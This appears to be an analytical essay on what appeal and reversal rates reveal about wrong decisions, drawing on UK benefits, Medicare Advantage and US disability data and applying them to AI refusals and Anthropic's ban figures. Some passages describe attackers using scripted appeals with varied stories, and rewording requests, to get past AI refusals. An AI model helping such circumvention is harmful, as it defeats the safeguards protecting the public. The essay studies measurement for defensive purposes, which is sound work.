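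Each dispute has a position on a line, such as how careless a driver was. The law marks a point on that line, and the injured person wins if the driver was more careless than that. Both sides know where the legal point is, but each misjudges the position of their own case by a random amount. They go to trial only when the injured person is so much more optimistic than the driver that no settlement would suit both:

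*P* − *D* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

*P* is the injured person's estimate of her chance of winning, and *D* is the driver's estimate of that chance. *C* is their combined cost of a trial, *S* is the cost of settling, and *J* is the sum in dispute. If a trial costs $20,000 more than a settlement and $100,000 is at stake, their estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points for the case to go to trial.

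In Klerman and Lee's illustration, the injured person thinks her case sits exactly at the legal threshold, so she gives herself a 50% chance of winning. The driver's estimate of the case is one standard deviation lower, so he puts her chance at 16%. With a gap of 34 points, they go to trial. If both estimates lie two standard deviations further in the driver's favour, the chances become 2.2% and 0.1%. The two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but their estimates of her chance now differ by only 2.1 points, so they settle.

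Most cases that reach trial are therefore close. Priest and Klein predicted that when both sides have the same amount at stake, the share of trials that plaintiffs win will approach 50% as both sides get better at judging their cases, whatever the law or the mix of disputes.

According to Klerman and Lee, a large body of evidence supports the claim that tried cases are not a random sample. There is only modest support for the 50% prediction, and partial support for the prediction that the side with more at stake will win more often. But *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that settlements and court awards in New York had remarkably similar distributions, and suggested that selection there might be small or absent. Measuring selection in each system is therefore safer than assuming its size.

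Refusals don't meet most of the model's assumptions. Users don't know where the decision threshold is, nobody bargains, and the company writes the rule, applies it and would also decide the appeal. The stakes are unequal too, because wrongly releasing one response could harm the company far more than one refusal harms a typical user. So there is no reason to expect a reversal rate near 50%, or to treat one as a sign that the appeals process works well.

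Settling easy cases early changes which cases remain, and this part of the theory does carry over. If a company adds an automated recheck that corrects obvious mistakes, its human reviewers will see harder appeals and probably reverse fewer of them, even though the service has improved.

### Grievances that never become appeals

Both theories start with a person who knows she has lost and is deciding what to do. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) started earlier, with people who have been harmed and may not know it. They described three steps. *Naming* is recognising that an experience was harmful. *Blaming* is holding someone responsible for it and believing that something could be done. *Claiming* is asking that person or organisation for a remedy.

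Their example of naming is asbestosis, a lung disease. For years, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. They began to claim compensation only when they came to see their breathlessness as a problem. Even then, a worker might not blame the employer or the insulation's manufacturer, or might complain only at home. Felstiner and colleagues reported that only a small fraction of harmful experiences become disputes and that most of the others drop out in these early steps.

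Reforms meant to make appeals fairer, such as waiving fees or simplifying forms, help people at the last step. If education and social position have already determined who gets that far, these reforms give a further advantage to people who already had one.

People who don't know they have a grievance are also hard to study, because a researcher's questions may alert them to it. Workers asked about their breathing, for example, may realize only then that they are ill. But Felstiner and colleagues noted that a researcher could find the victims of unfair loan contracts just by reading the contracts. An AI company can likewise find wrongly refused users by reading its refusal logs.

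Research on homelessness in England and Wales shows how few people may use even a very easy appeal. Someone refused housing help by a council can ask for an internal review within 21 days. The applicant needs no legal knowledge and only has to wait while a more senior officer looks at the whole case again. *Reconsidering Mandatory Reconsideration* (Cowan, Dymond and colleagues, 2017) reports five surveys of councils conducted between 1998 and 2014. In the last survey, 61% of the councils that answered had received five or fewer review requests in six months, in a year when councils turned down 57,520 applications. The survey doesn't give an exact rate because it recorded requests in bands, and fewer than half of councils replied, but the paper calls the share of aggrieved applicants who ask for a review "tiny".

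The filing rule does not explain this well. The applicant may have nowhere to live, so *V* is enormous, and a short letter costs almost nothing. Under the rule, nearly everyone with any hope of winning should therefore file. Cowan and colleagues spent about a year in each of two councils, interviewed people who had lost, and found that one reason for not asking was fatigue. According to a summary of the team's 2003 findings in Mark Prichard's *Jan Luba* (2017), many applicants also didn't realise that they could ask, even though the council had told them in writing. Counting exhaustion as part of *c* would make the rule fit, but if *c* can include anything that stops people, the rule no longer predicts who will file unless someone measures those obstacles separately.

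People who do ask for a review increasingly have help, although the process was intended for people acting alone. In 1998, 10% of councils said that lawyers represented at least half of the people seeking reviews, and by 2014 the figure was 37%. Bringing a lawyer had come to seem prudent, and managers at two of three councils the researchers studied closely said they generally encouraged people to get advice first.

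The evidence on British benefits is similar. Mullen's *Internal Review Systems and Administrative Justice* (2021) describes "mandatory reconsideration", a review by the benefits department that claimants must go through before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. The review is free, but claimants told the department's own researchers that it was long, complex and prone to error. Organisations that support claimants told a parliamentary committee that some people give up after it even though they don't accept the result. Mullen thinks having several stages is itself likely to wear people down.

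Even a person's own view of their chances may not decide whether they appeal. An article in Tax Adviser quotes a survey of people in dispute with HMRC, the UK tax authority. Perceived barriers kept a fair number of those who lost at internal review from going on to a tribunal, whether or not they expected to win. *Mullen* also describes a case where appealing closed off a better option. Student visa applicants could not make a fresh application while a review was pending, so the length of the review regularly put them off asking for one. An AI company would create the same problem if it stopped users from retrying a request while an appeal was open.

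### Disability claims, stage by stage

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides claims, usually after an assessment by a health professional. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions, made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, through every later stage up to March 2026. The percentages have different denominators and are easy to misread, so the last column below converts them all to approximate numbers per 1,000 initial decisions.

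| What happened | Published figure | Percentage of what | Per 1,000 initial decisions |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| DWP awarded PIP | 54% | All initial decisions | 540 |
| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% | All initial decisions, including awards | 200 |
| DWP changed the award on reconsideration | 16% | Completed reconsiderations, except withdrawn ones | 30 |
| Claimant appealed | 34% | Completed reconsiderations, except withdrawn ones | 70 |
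| DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | Appeals | 13 |
| Tribunal overturned the decision | 65% | Decisions that the tribunal settled at a hearing | 30 |

DWP also reports two of these rows as shares of all initial decisions: claimants appealed 7% of them, and the tribunal overturned 3% at a hearing. The 65% and the 3% count the same successful appeals as shares of different totals. For every 1,000 initial decisions, the tribunal decided about 46 at a hearing, and the claimant won about 30 of those.

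Neither number is DWP's error rate. About 7% of decisions changed after someone objected, or somewhat less if some claimants gained at more than one stage. The 3% figure is lower because it leaves out the cases that DWP itself changed. All of these figures may rise a little, since people with recent decisions still had time to appeal.

The 7% figure understates how often people with something to contest appealed, because the denominator includes everyone who got what they asked for. If only the 46% who received no award had something to contest, the appeal rate would be about 15%. The true rate is between 7% and 15%, because people can also appeal when their award is too low.

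DWP's reviews of existing awards show how common that is. Of 2.6 million such reviews in the same period, 93% left the person with an award, so roughly 180,000 people lost theirs. Yet DWP received 300,000 requests for reconsideration, so many must have come from people who still had an award and wanted a better one. AI companies will face the same question with fallbacks, where the user gets an answer but not from the model they chose. If a company counts only outright blocks as adverse decisions, its appeal rate will look higher than if it counts fallbacks too.

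Out of every 100 completed reconsiderations of an initial decision, DWP changed the award in 16, and 34 led to an appeal. At least 50 therefore ended with no change and no appeal so far. That is about 95 people per 1,000 initial decisions, compared with 70 who appealed. Nobody knows how many of those 95 would have won. If just one in five would have, that would add 19 wrong decisions to the 30 that the tribunal corrected.

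People who already had an award were more likely to appeal. After reconsideration, 37% of award-review cases led to an appeal, compared with 34% of cases from initial decisions. The real gap is probably wider, because DWP had already changed more of the award-review decisions at reconsideration (28%, compared with 16%). If nobody appealed after getting a change, about 51% of people whose award-review decision stayed the same appealed, compared with about 40% of those whose initial decision stayed the same.

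These existing claimants also did better. DWP conceded 45% of their appeals before the hearing, and the tribunal still overturned 80% of the decisions it heard. Shavell's theory could explain the difference, since people with stronger cases should file more often. Experience could explain it equally well, since someone who has already been through an assessment knows what the rules require. Losing money she already lives on is also easier to recognise as a harm than never receiving it. The 80% is harder to reconcile with Priest and Klein, who would expect so many early concessions to leave close cases, with nearer to 50% overturned.

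Health may also affect who appeals. A psychiatric disorder was the main condition in 40% of PIP assessments over five years, and a dispute that lasts months may be especially hard for someone with severe anxiety or depression. In April 2026, the typical reconsideration of a new claim took 43 days, down from 79 a quarter earlier, and claimants can't appeal until that wait is over. The national totals don't show whether illness makes people give up, because they don't separate claimants by condition at each stage.

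They do show that the success rate at hearings is a poor guide to how many people appeal. Mullen reports the same measures for decisions from 2013 to 2019, when 41% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal and the tribunal overturned 66% of the decisions it heard. In the later period, the share appealed fell to 34%, but the overturn rate was almost unchanged at 65%.

### One thousand refusals

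Who chooses to appeal can strongly affect what a reviewer sees. For example, suppose an AI company issues 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. Appeals come from 20% of the wrongly refused users and 1% of the 900 rightly refused users, and the reviewer never makes a mistake.

| | 1% of the rightly refused appeal | 5% of the rightly refused appeal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appeals from the wrongly refused | 20 | 20 |
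| Appeals from the rightly refused | 9 | 45 |
| All appeals | 29 | 65 |
| Reversal rate | 20 of 29 (69%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |
| Share of all refusals that were wrong | 10% | 10% |

The reversal rate falls by more than half between the two columns, even though the classifier is the same. The only change is that 36 more people with bad cases appealed, perhaps because the company made the appeal button bigger. A manager who mistook the reversal rate for an error rate would wrongly conclude that the classifier had improved.

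The odds that an appeal is justified equal the odds that a refusal is wrong, multiplied by how many times more likely wrongly refused people are to appeal than correctly refused people. In the example, the odds that a refusal is wrong are 1 to 9. If 20% of wrongly refused people appeal and 1% of correctly refused people do, the multiplier is 20 and the odds that an appeal is justified are 20 to 9. If the second rate is 5% instead, the multiplier is 4 and the odds are 4 to 9.

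That multiplier measures how well Shavell's sorting works, but outsiders can't see it. Two companies can have the same reversal rate even if one's classifier makes far more mistakes. If 200 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong and 2.25% of the rightly refused appealed, the reviewer would reverse 40 of 58 appeals, which is again 69%, although the classifier would have made twice as many mistakes.

In both columns, 80 wrongly refused users never appeal, so even a perfect reviewer cannot help them. *An inspection of administrative reviews*, a report on UK immigration decisions from a 2025 inspection, makes the similar point that overturn rates indicate the quality of the original decisions only if the reviews are sound and dissatisfied people regard them as an effective remedy.

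### Why AI refusals will produce different appellants

A PIP claimant who wins an appeal may receive thousands of pounds. A user usually loses very little from a single AI refusal, which changes who will find it worthwhile to appeal. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Who is deciding | Expected gain from one appeal (*pV*) | Cost of filing (*c*) | Files? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Student, wrongly refused once | 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 | $3 | No |
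| Biologist, wrongly refused 200 times | 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 | $3 | No |
| Doctor, rightly refused | 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 | $3 | Yes |
| Attacker with a script | 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 | $0.01 | Yes |

With these numbers, the only people who file are those whom the company was right to refuse. The biologist's case is the most troubling because she loses $400 in total, but only $2 at a time, so no single appeal is worth filing. If one appeal could cover all 200 questions, her expected gain would be $360 and she would file. The scope of a successful appeal therefore affects who files as well as what they win.

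Rewording a request is usually easier than appealing. An AI user can often get a different decision by rephrasing a request and resubmitting it a minute later. A benefits claimant can't do the same by describing her illness differently. This reduces *V* to the difference between winning the appeal and what rewording would have produced. Rewording works rather like settlement in Priest and Klein's model, because it removes the easily resolved cases and leaves the reviewer with requests that rewording wouldn't get accepted. Unlike a settlement, it usually gives the company no acknowledgement that the first refusal was a mistake. Experienced users are likely to be the best at rewording, as are attackers, who have the most reason to practise.

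Users can also take the question to a rival service, and again the company hears nothing from them. If virologists lack that option, they may make up a large share of appellants even if the company makes just as many mistakes in other subjects.

A company can use its own logs to count how many users reworded their request after a refusal, accepted an answer from a fallback model, or ended the conversation. It can't tell from the logs whether someone who left found the answer elsewhere or gave up. To learn that, it would have to ask a random sample of refused users a short question, which would be more informative than waiting for the few who write in.

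Some users could not answer even that question, because they never learn of the refusal. A person using another company's study app, for example, may see only a blank reply or a generic error and conclude that the app is broken or that she asked badly. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, she has not named the harm, or she blames the wrong party. She will not file an appeal, however strong her case or simple the form.

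Attackers are at the other extreme, and courts and benefits agencies face no close equivalent. A person gains nothing by submitting a hopeless PIP claim a thousand times, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can have software file a thousand appeals with slightly different stories and needs only one to succeed. Failed appeals may also be useful if the pattern of results reveals which stories come closest to working. The filing rule then favours an appeal even when there is practically no chance of a reversal.

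A single attacker of this kind could badly distort the reversal rate. If one script added 1,000 unjustified appeals to the 29 in the example above, a perfect reviewer would still reverse 20, but the reversal rate would drop from 69% to 2%. Counting each appellant once would remove most of that distortion, provided the attacker couldn't open more accounts.

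## What reversal rates say about error

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, which is part of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million of these requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. KFF found that patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

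The 80.7% reversal rate covers only the roughly 470,000 denials that someone chose to appeal, so it doesn't mean that four in five of all denials were wrong. About 3.6 million others were not appealed, and neither the reversal rate nor the appeal rate shows how many of those were wrong.

### The range of error rates that fits the figures

At these rates, patients appeal 115 of every 1,000 denials. Insurers reverse 93 of those and uphold 22. If we assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes, the 93 reversed denials were wrong and the 22 upheld were right. The total number of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 93, if all 885 unappealed denials were right, to 978, if they were all wrong.

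With *a* for the appeal rate and *r* for the reversal rate, the general rule is:

*ar* ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ *ar* + (1 − *a*)

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the share of wrong denials was therefore between 9.3% and 97.8%. The gap between the bounds is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A different reversal rate would move both bounds by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. If the insurers had reversed half of the appeals, the range would have been 5.8% to 94.3%.

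Neither end is plausible, but ruling them out takes outside information. More appeals would narrow the range, but even if patients appealed half of all denials, it would still be 50 points wide. If we also assume that people who were wrongly denied are at least as likely to appeal as those who were rightly denied, as Shavell's theory suggests, then unappealed denials can't be wrong more often than appealed ones, and the upper bound falls to *r*, or 80.7%. The assumption may fail if the people with the best cases are too ill to file or, like the nursing student, have too little to gain.

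The most effective remedy is to check a random sample of the unappealed denials. If 20% of the sample were wrong, the estimated overall error rate would be 9.3% + 0.885 × 20%, or about 27%, with some sampling error.

The Supreme Court considered similar figures in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same disability programme. According to a footnote in the opinion, the 58.6% covered only the reconsideration decisions that people had appealed. Reversals at all stages combined came to 12.2% of all denials. About three quarters of those reversals happened at reconsideration, where the median wait was only two months, and excluding them gave 3.3%.

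The Court was right that the highest figure overstated the problem, but it called the 12.2% an "overall rate of error" when it is only the lower bound. The 12.2% is the error rate only if every unappealed denial was correct. Reading the 3% for PIP hearings as DWP's error rate makes the same mistake.

The opinion also warned that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness, because people could submit new evidence at any stage and doctors carried out fresh examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases. This affects the lower bound too, since some reversals may have rested on facts that the agency didn't have when it made the first decision.

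### The same cases, decided three times

In the late 1970s, administrative law judges were hearing more disability appeals every year and granting a larger share of them. Congress wanted to know why, so the Social Security Administration had two other units re-decide 3,600 cases that its judges had recently decided. Neither unit knew how the judge had ruled, and both worked from the file, without seeing the claimant. *The Bellmon Report* (Social Security Administration, 1982) gives the results.

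| Who decided | Whose rules they applied | Share of cases allowed |
|---|---|---:|
| Administrative law judges | The judges' | 64% |
| Appeals Council, which reviews the judges | The judges' | 48% |
| Office of Assessment, which checks the state agencies | The state agencies' | 13% |

State agencies had already turned these claimants down, so the judges' 64% is a reversal rate. The Administration's own examiners, applying the rules that the agencies had to follow, would have reversed only 13%. The share of denials that were errors could therefore be 13%, 48% or 64%, depending on whose decision we treat as correct.

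Part of the gap came from different standards. State agencies had to follow a detailed operating manual that didn't bind the judges. The judges allowed 18% of all the cases because the claimant could not manage even sedentary work. The manual had no such category, so the Office of Assessment allowed none on that basis. Judges also gave weight to a doctor's opinion that his or her own patient was disabled, while the agencies relied mainly on a government physician's reading of the medical findings. An AI company would see the same gap if its reviewers could consider a user's profession and its classifier could not. Many reversals would then show only that the reviewers had a more generous rule.

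The Appeals Council disagreed with the judges in about 31% of cases, although both were supposed to apply the same standards. It denied 37% of the cases that judges had allowed and allowed 21% of those they had denied. Even when both allowed a claim, they often did so for different reasons.

The judges also differed from one another, with those with the highest allowance rates allowing 81% of their cases in the sample and those with the lowest allowing 50%. The Council allowed nearly the same share of both groups' cases, 46% and 47%, which suggests that the difference came mostly from the judges rather than their cases.

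Inconsistency alone can produce a sizable reversal rate. If a classifier's refusals were all correct but the reviewer, like the Council, allowed 21% of the cases that the first decision-maker denied, the company would still report that about one appeal in five succeeds.

The Administration also tested the effect of new information. It took 1,000 of the cases, removed everything that came from the claimant's appearance at the hearing, and gave them to 48 judges to decide again. The original judges had allowed 63%, but the new judges allowed 46%. When the Administration also removed the evidence added after the state agency's final decision, the figure fell to 31%. The Administration cautioned that the study procedure might have affected the results. If the results are roughly right, about half of the judges' reversals depended on information the state agency had never seen.

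Whether a reversal based on new evidence counts as an error depends on what the company wants to know. Suppose a classifier blocks a pharmacist's question, but the company's rules allow answering it for pharmacists. The block was a false refusal, but nothing in her message showed her profession, so the company could not fix this by making the classifier more accurate at interpreting messages. It would have to learn her profession some other way.

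### Why insurers reversed 95% of nursing-facility appeals

Most Medicare Advantage figures combine every kind of treatment. In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), who audits the department's programmes, published two reports that separate three kinds of care patients may need after a hospital stay. The reports cover requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024.

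The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, and that insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. The office's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed only 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions.

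KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) supplies the remaining appeal rates. The table converts the percentages to approximate counts per 1,000 requests. Its last row applies the bounds, again on the assumption that reviewers are always right.

| Per 1,000 requests | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
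|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denied | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Reversed | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Reversal rate | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Possible share of denials that were wrong | 17% to 99% | 13% to 82% | 13% to 77% |

For every 1,000 requests, insurers reversed four times as many denials for long-term care hospitals as for nursing facilities, even though nursing facilities had by far the highest reversal rate. Insurers denied a far larger share of the requests for long-term care hospitals, and patients appealed twice as large a share of those denials.

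The inspector general concluded only that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care and that the unappealed denials were a concern. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* made a stronger claim. LeadingAge represents care providers, who lose business when insurers deny these stays. It focused on naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of the nursing-facility requests and, according to LeadingAge, uses an algorithm. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials when patients appealed, and LeadingAge treated this as the algorithm's error rate. But the 97% excludes denials that nobody appealed. If patients appealed 18% of naviHealth's denials, the same share as for all nursing-facility denials, the reversals would show only that at least 17% of all its denials were wrong.

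Another possible reason for the 95%, according to KFF, is that giving in may be cheaper than fighting. *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Losing there hurts the insurer's star rating, the government's public score of plan quality. An insurer that denies 100 stays and concedes all 18 appeals avoids that risk and still doesn't pay for the other 82 stays.

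Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. A rate that high hardly helps separate right denials from wrong ones. Still, an insurer that expected the independent reviewer to uphold a denial would have less reason to reverse it, so a reversal is some evidence that the denial was weak.

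An AI company could have an even stronger reason to give in to appeals, because a few minutes of a reviewer's time may cost more than producing the answer the user wants. If its staff released every harmless-looking answer on request, its reversal rate would mainly reflect that practice.

KFF notes that some lawmakers want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned on appeal too often. An insurer could avoid the penalty by making better first decisions or by upholding more of its bad denials. In Medicare Advantage, the independent reviewer would catch at least some of those bad denials. An AI company that set its own staff a target for low reversal rates would have no such check.

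### An upheld refusal may still be wrong

The bounds so far assume that upheld denials were right. Some US states let patients take a dispute to independent medical experts after the insurer rejects their appeal. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes a study of 51,236 such cases in California, New York, Washington and Oregon between 2019 and 2023. The experts overturned 46% of the denials the insurers had upheld.

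The 46% rate doesn't show how often insurers get internal appeals wrong, because fewer than 1% of patients exhaust the insurer's process, and those who do are the most determined. Medicare Advantage gives a better estimate, because every denial that the insurer upholds goes to the independent reviewer even if the patient does nothing more. In 2022, that reviewer overturned only 3% of them, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. The programmes differ in other ways, including the services they cover, but the difference in which cases reach review could easily account for much of the gap between 3% and 46%.

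The final reviewer can be wrong too. GAO's *Social Security*, a 1989 report by Congress's audit agency, examined cases in which the Appeals Council took away benefits that a judge had allowed. When claimants appealed to federal court, the Council was upheld in only 12 of 136 cases. These were again cases that somebody had chosen to pursue, so the Council's overall record was probably better. But it is clearly risky to treat its decisions as the correct answers, as part of the Bellmon study did.

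The bounds can allow for mistaken reviewers. Let *t* be the share of reversals that corrected a real error, *u* the share of upheld denials that were wrong, and *n* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Then:

share of denials that were wrong = *art* + *a*(1 − *r*)*u* + (1 − *a*)*n*

With the 2024 Medicare Advantage figures, this becomes 9.3% × *t* + 2.2% × *u* + 88.5% × *n*. If none of the reversals corrected an error, the lower bound would fall to zero, and if every upheld denial was wrong, the upper bound would rise to 100%. But uncertainty about the reviewers' decisions can change the overall error rate by at most 11.5 percentage points, while uncertainty about the unappealed denials can change it by up to 88.5. If an insurer or an AI company has a low appeal rate, studying its reviewers' mistakes is worthwhile for the people who appeal, but will reveal little about the overall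 error rate.

An AI company should also be wary of a low reversal rate if an AI model reviews the classifier's refusals. A reviewing model that learned from the same examples as the classifier could make the same mistakes and uphold wrong refusals. The company would see few reversals and might conclude that its classifier was accurate.

### Do more appeals mean fewer reversals?

A higher appeal rate may lower the reversal rate, because people with strong cases seem likely to appeal first, so additional appeals would be weaker. This happened in the example of 1,000 refusals when more of the rightly refused users appealed. If this were a general rule, a company could predict its reversal rate from its appeal rate, or excuse a high reversal rate by pointing out how few people appeal.

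Medicare Advantage insurers don't fit the rule. In 2024, KFF found that Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%). CVS had the highest appeal rate (19.9%), and Centene had the highest reversal rate (95.5%). CVS still reversed more than 90% of its appealed denials, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High*.

The pattern was similar a year earlier. Becker's *Medicare Advantage insurers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* (2025) lists both rates for nine groups of insurers in 2023. The correlation between them is 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose together in a straight line. Without Kaiser, which is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, the correlation is still 0.58. Nine groups are too few to establish a general rule, but they don't support the idea that more appeals mean fewer reversals.

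Other comparisons point in different directions.

| Comparison | Appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage insurers, 2019 to 2024 | Rose from 7.5% to 11.5% of denials | Stayed above 80% |
| US disability hearings, 1970 to 1980 | Rose from 34,000 to 172,000 cases a year | Rose from 42% to 58% |
| Independent review in Medicare Advantage, 2016 to 2022 | Rose from 3.1 to 5.6 per 1,000 members | Fell from 7.1% to 3.0% |
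| Nursing facilities compared with long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 18% and 36% of denials | 95% and 36% |

If the reversal rate in 2019 was about 83%, as it was in 2022, the additional Medicare Advantage appeals would have succeeded roughly three quarters of the time. This assumes the denials were equally sound in both years. The estimate suggests that many people with good cases did not appeal in 2019, and some probably still don't.

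Disability hearings show how appeals and reversals can rise together. State agencies allowed around 40% of first claims for most of the 1970s, but only 33% in 1980, after the Social Security Administration tightened its management of the agencies. If the judges hearing appeals kept applying the same standards, they would have received more claims of the kind they had always allowed. The Administration thought this explanation likely but could not prove it. An AI company that lowered its classifier's threshold for refusing requests could likewise expect more refusals, more appeals and a higher reversal rate.

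In Medicare Advantage, the reversal rate at independent review fell, and an increase in weak cases cannot fully explain the drop. More weak cases would lower the rate without reducing the number of successful appeals, but that number also fell, from about 0.22 to 0.17 per 1,000 members. The Commonwealth Fund suggests that insurers may have become better at applying Medicare's rules, perhaps because the review results affect their star ratings.

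When few people appeal, their cases aren't necessarily strong. In the plans Americans buy through government insurance marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2024, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Reversals can also be rare when there are many appeals. California's independent reviewers decided 152,351 disputes over treatment for injured workers in 2025 and overturned only 10.2%, according to Insurance Journal's *California Independent Medical Review Overturns 10.2% of Treatment Requests* (2026).

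The rule probably holds when the first decisions stay the same and appealing becomes easier. In most real comparisons, the quality of the denials, the kind of case or the reviewer's standards also differ, and any of these can outweigh the effect of easier appeals.

Changes in how insurers report their results can also look like a trend. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a Medicare Advantage reversal rate of 67% for 2025. The rate was 80.7% the year before, but the new figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers also may not have counted the same stages of appeal, because CMS seems to have clarified only in early 2026 that they should include external reviews.

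KFF also had to average the insurers differently. Insurers had to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its number of members. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One receives 10,000 appeals and reverses 90%, and the other receives 1,000 and reverses 40%. Together they reverse 85% of their appeals, but an average weighted by membership gives 65%. The reversal rate may have fallen in 2025, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

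### Anthropic's account bans

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes appeal figures for individual refusals, but Anthropic does for account bans. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages in this table come from the company's rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned as a share of appeals | Overturned as a share of bans |
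|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its bans in the latest period, but the share of bans that were wrong could be higher. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, that share could be anywhere from 0.37% to 96.9%, depending on how many of the unappealed bans were wrong. The top of that range is implausible because many of the banned accounts presumably belonged to spammers or other abusers who had no reason to appeal, but we can't tell from these figures alone how much lower the true share is.

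The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6% in six months. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic banned more people by mistake. Bans increased almost eightfold, and enforcement that expands that quickly may well become less accurate.

Anthropic may instead have started banning different kinds of accounts. Suppose that 1.45 million of the 2026 bans were like those of the previous half-year, with the same 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The other 9.95 million bans would then account for 346,000 appeals, of which 40,300, or 11.6%, succeeded. In that case, Anthropic's older kind of enforcement would be as accurate as before, and the whole increase would come from the new kinds of bans.

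A change in how Anthropic describes its bans makes this more plausible but doesn't settle it. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, while Anthropic (2026) added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. A user banned for being in the wrong country may be able to disprove the charge with a document, which is harder to do with an accusation of misuse. But the longer description already accompanied the figures for the second half of 2025, when only 3.3% of appeals succeeded. If bans over location or terms caused the increase, their number must have grown later.

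Anthropic may also have given reviewers more time, let them consider new evidence or told them to be more lenient. It may have granted a large batch of appeals after discovering a single technical fault. Any of these would raise the success rate even if the company's other bans were as accurate as before.

The mix of people appealing might also have changed. The appeal rate hardly changed, but the same 3.5% could include more users with good cases and fewer with bad ones. One person may also file several appeals, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts them separately.

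The 10.6% may not be a true reversal rate, which would count only decided appeals. Anthropic doesn't say how many appeals were still undecided in June, or whether some of the 42,000 reversals came from appeals filed in 2025 rather than from the 398,000. The backlog could be large, since the company warns users that its replies are slower than normal.

Anthropic could rule out several of these explanations by publishing appeal results by ban reason and by month of appeal. It would still know little about the 11 million bans that nobody appealed. If 1% of those were mistakes, that would be 110,000 wrong bans, more than twice as many as it overturned.

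## Measuring wrong refusals with a random audit

To find out how often its refusals are wrong, a company has to check refusals that nobody appealed. It can do this with an audit sample, a random sample of initial decisions that reviewers examine whether or not anyone appealed. Because the sample is random, the share of refusals that reviewers find wrong is an estimate for all refusals, and the company can calculate how far off that estimate is likely to be.

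### An audit of Medicare Advantage denials

The US health department's inspector general has run an audit of this kind on Medicare Advantage insurers. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022), covers denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The office drew 250 of them at random and discarded three that didn't qualify.

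| Insurers | Eligible denials that week | Denials checked | Denials that each checked case represents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two with the most denials | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
| Four in the middle | 4,582 | 77 | 60 |
| Nine with the fewest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |

Specialists in Medicare's rules compared each denial with the rule the insurer had cited. If the case depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records. A physician who thought the patient needed the treatment, or who wanted a second opinion, took the case to a panel of three, which had to reach a consensus. A rules specialist then confirmed that the request met Medicare's other requirements.

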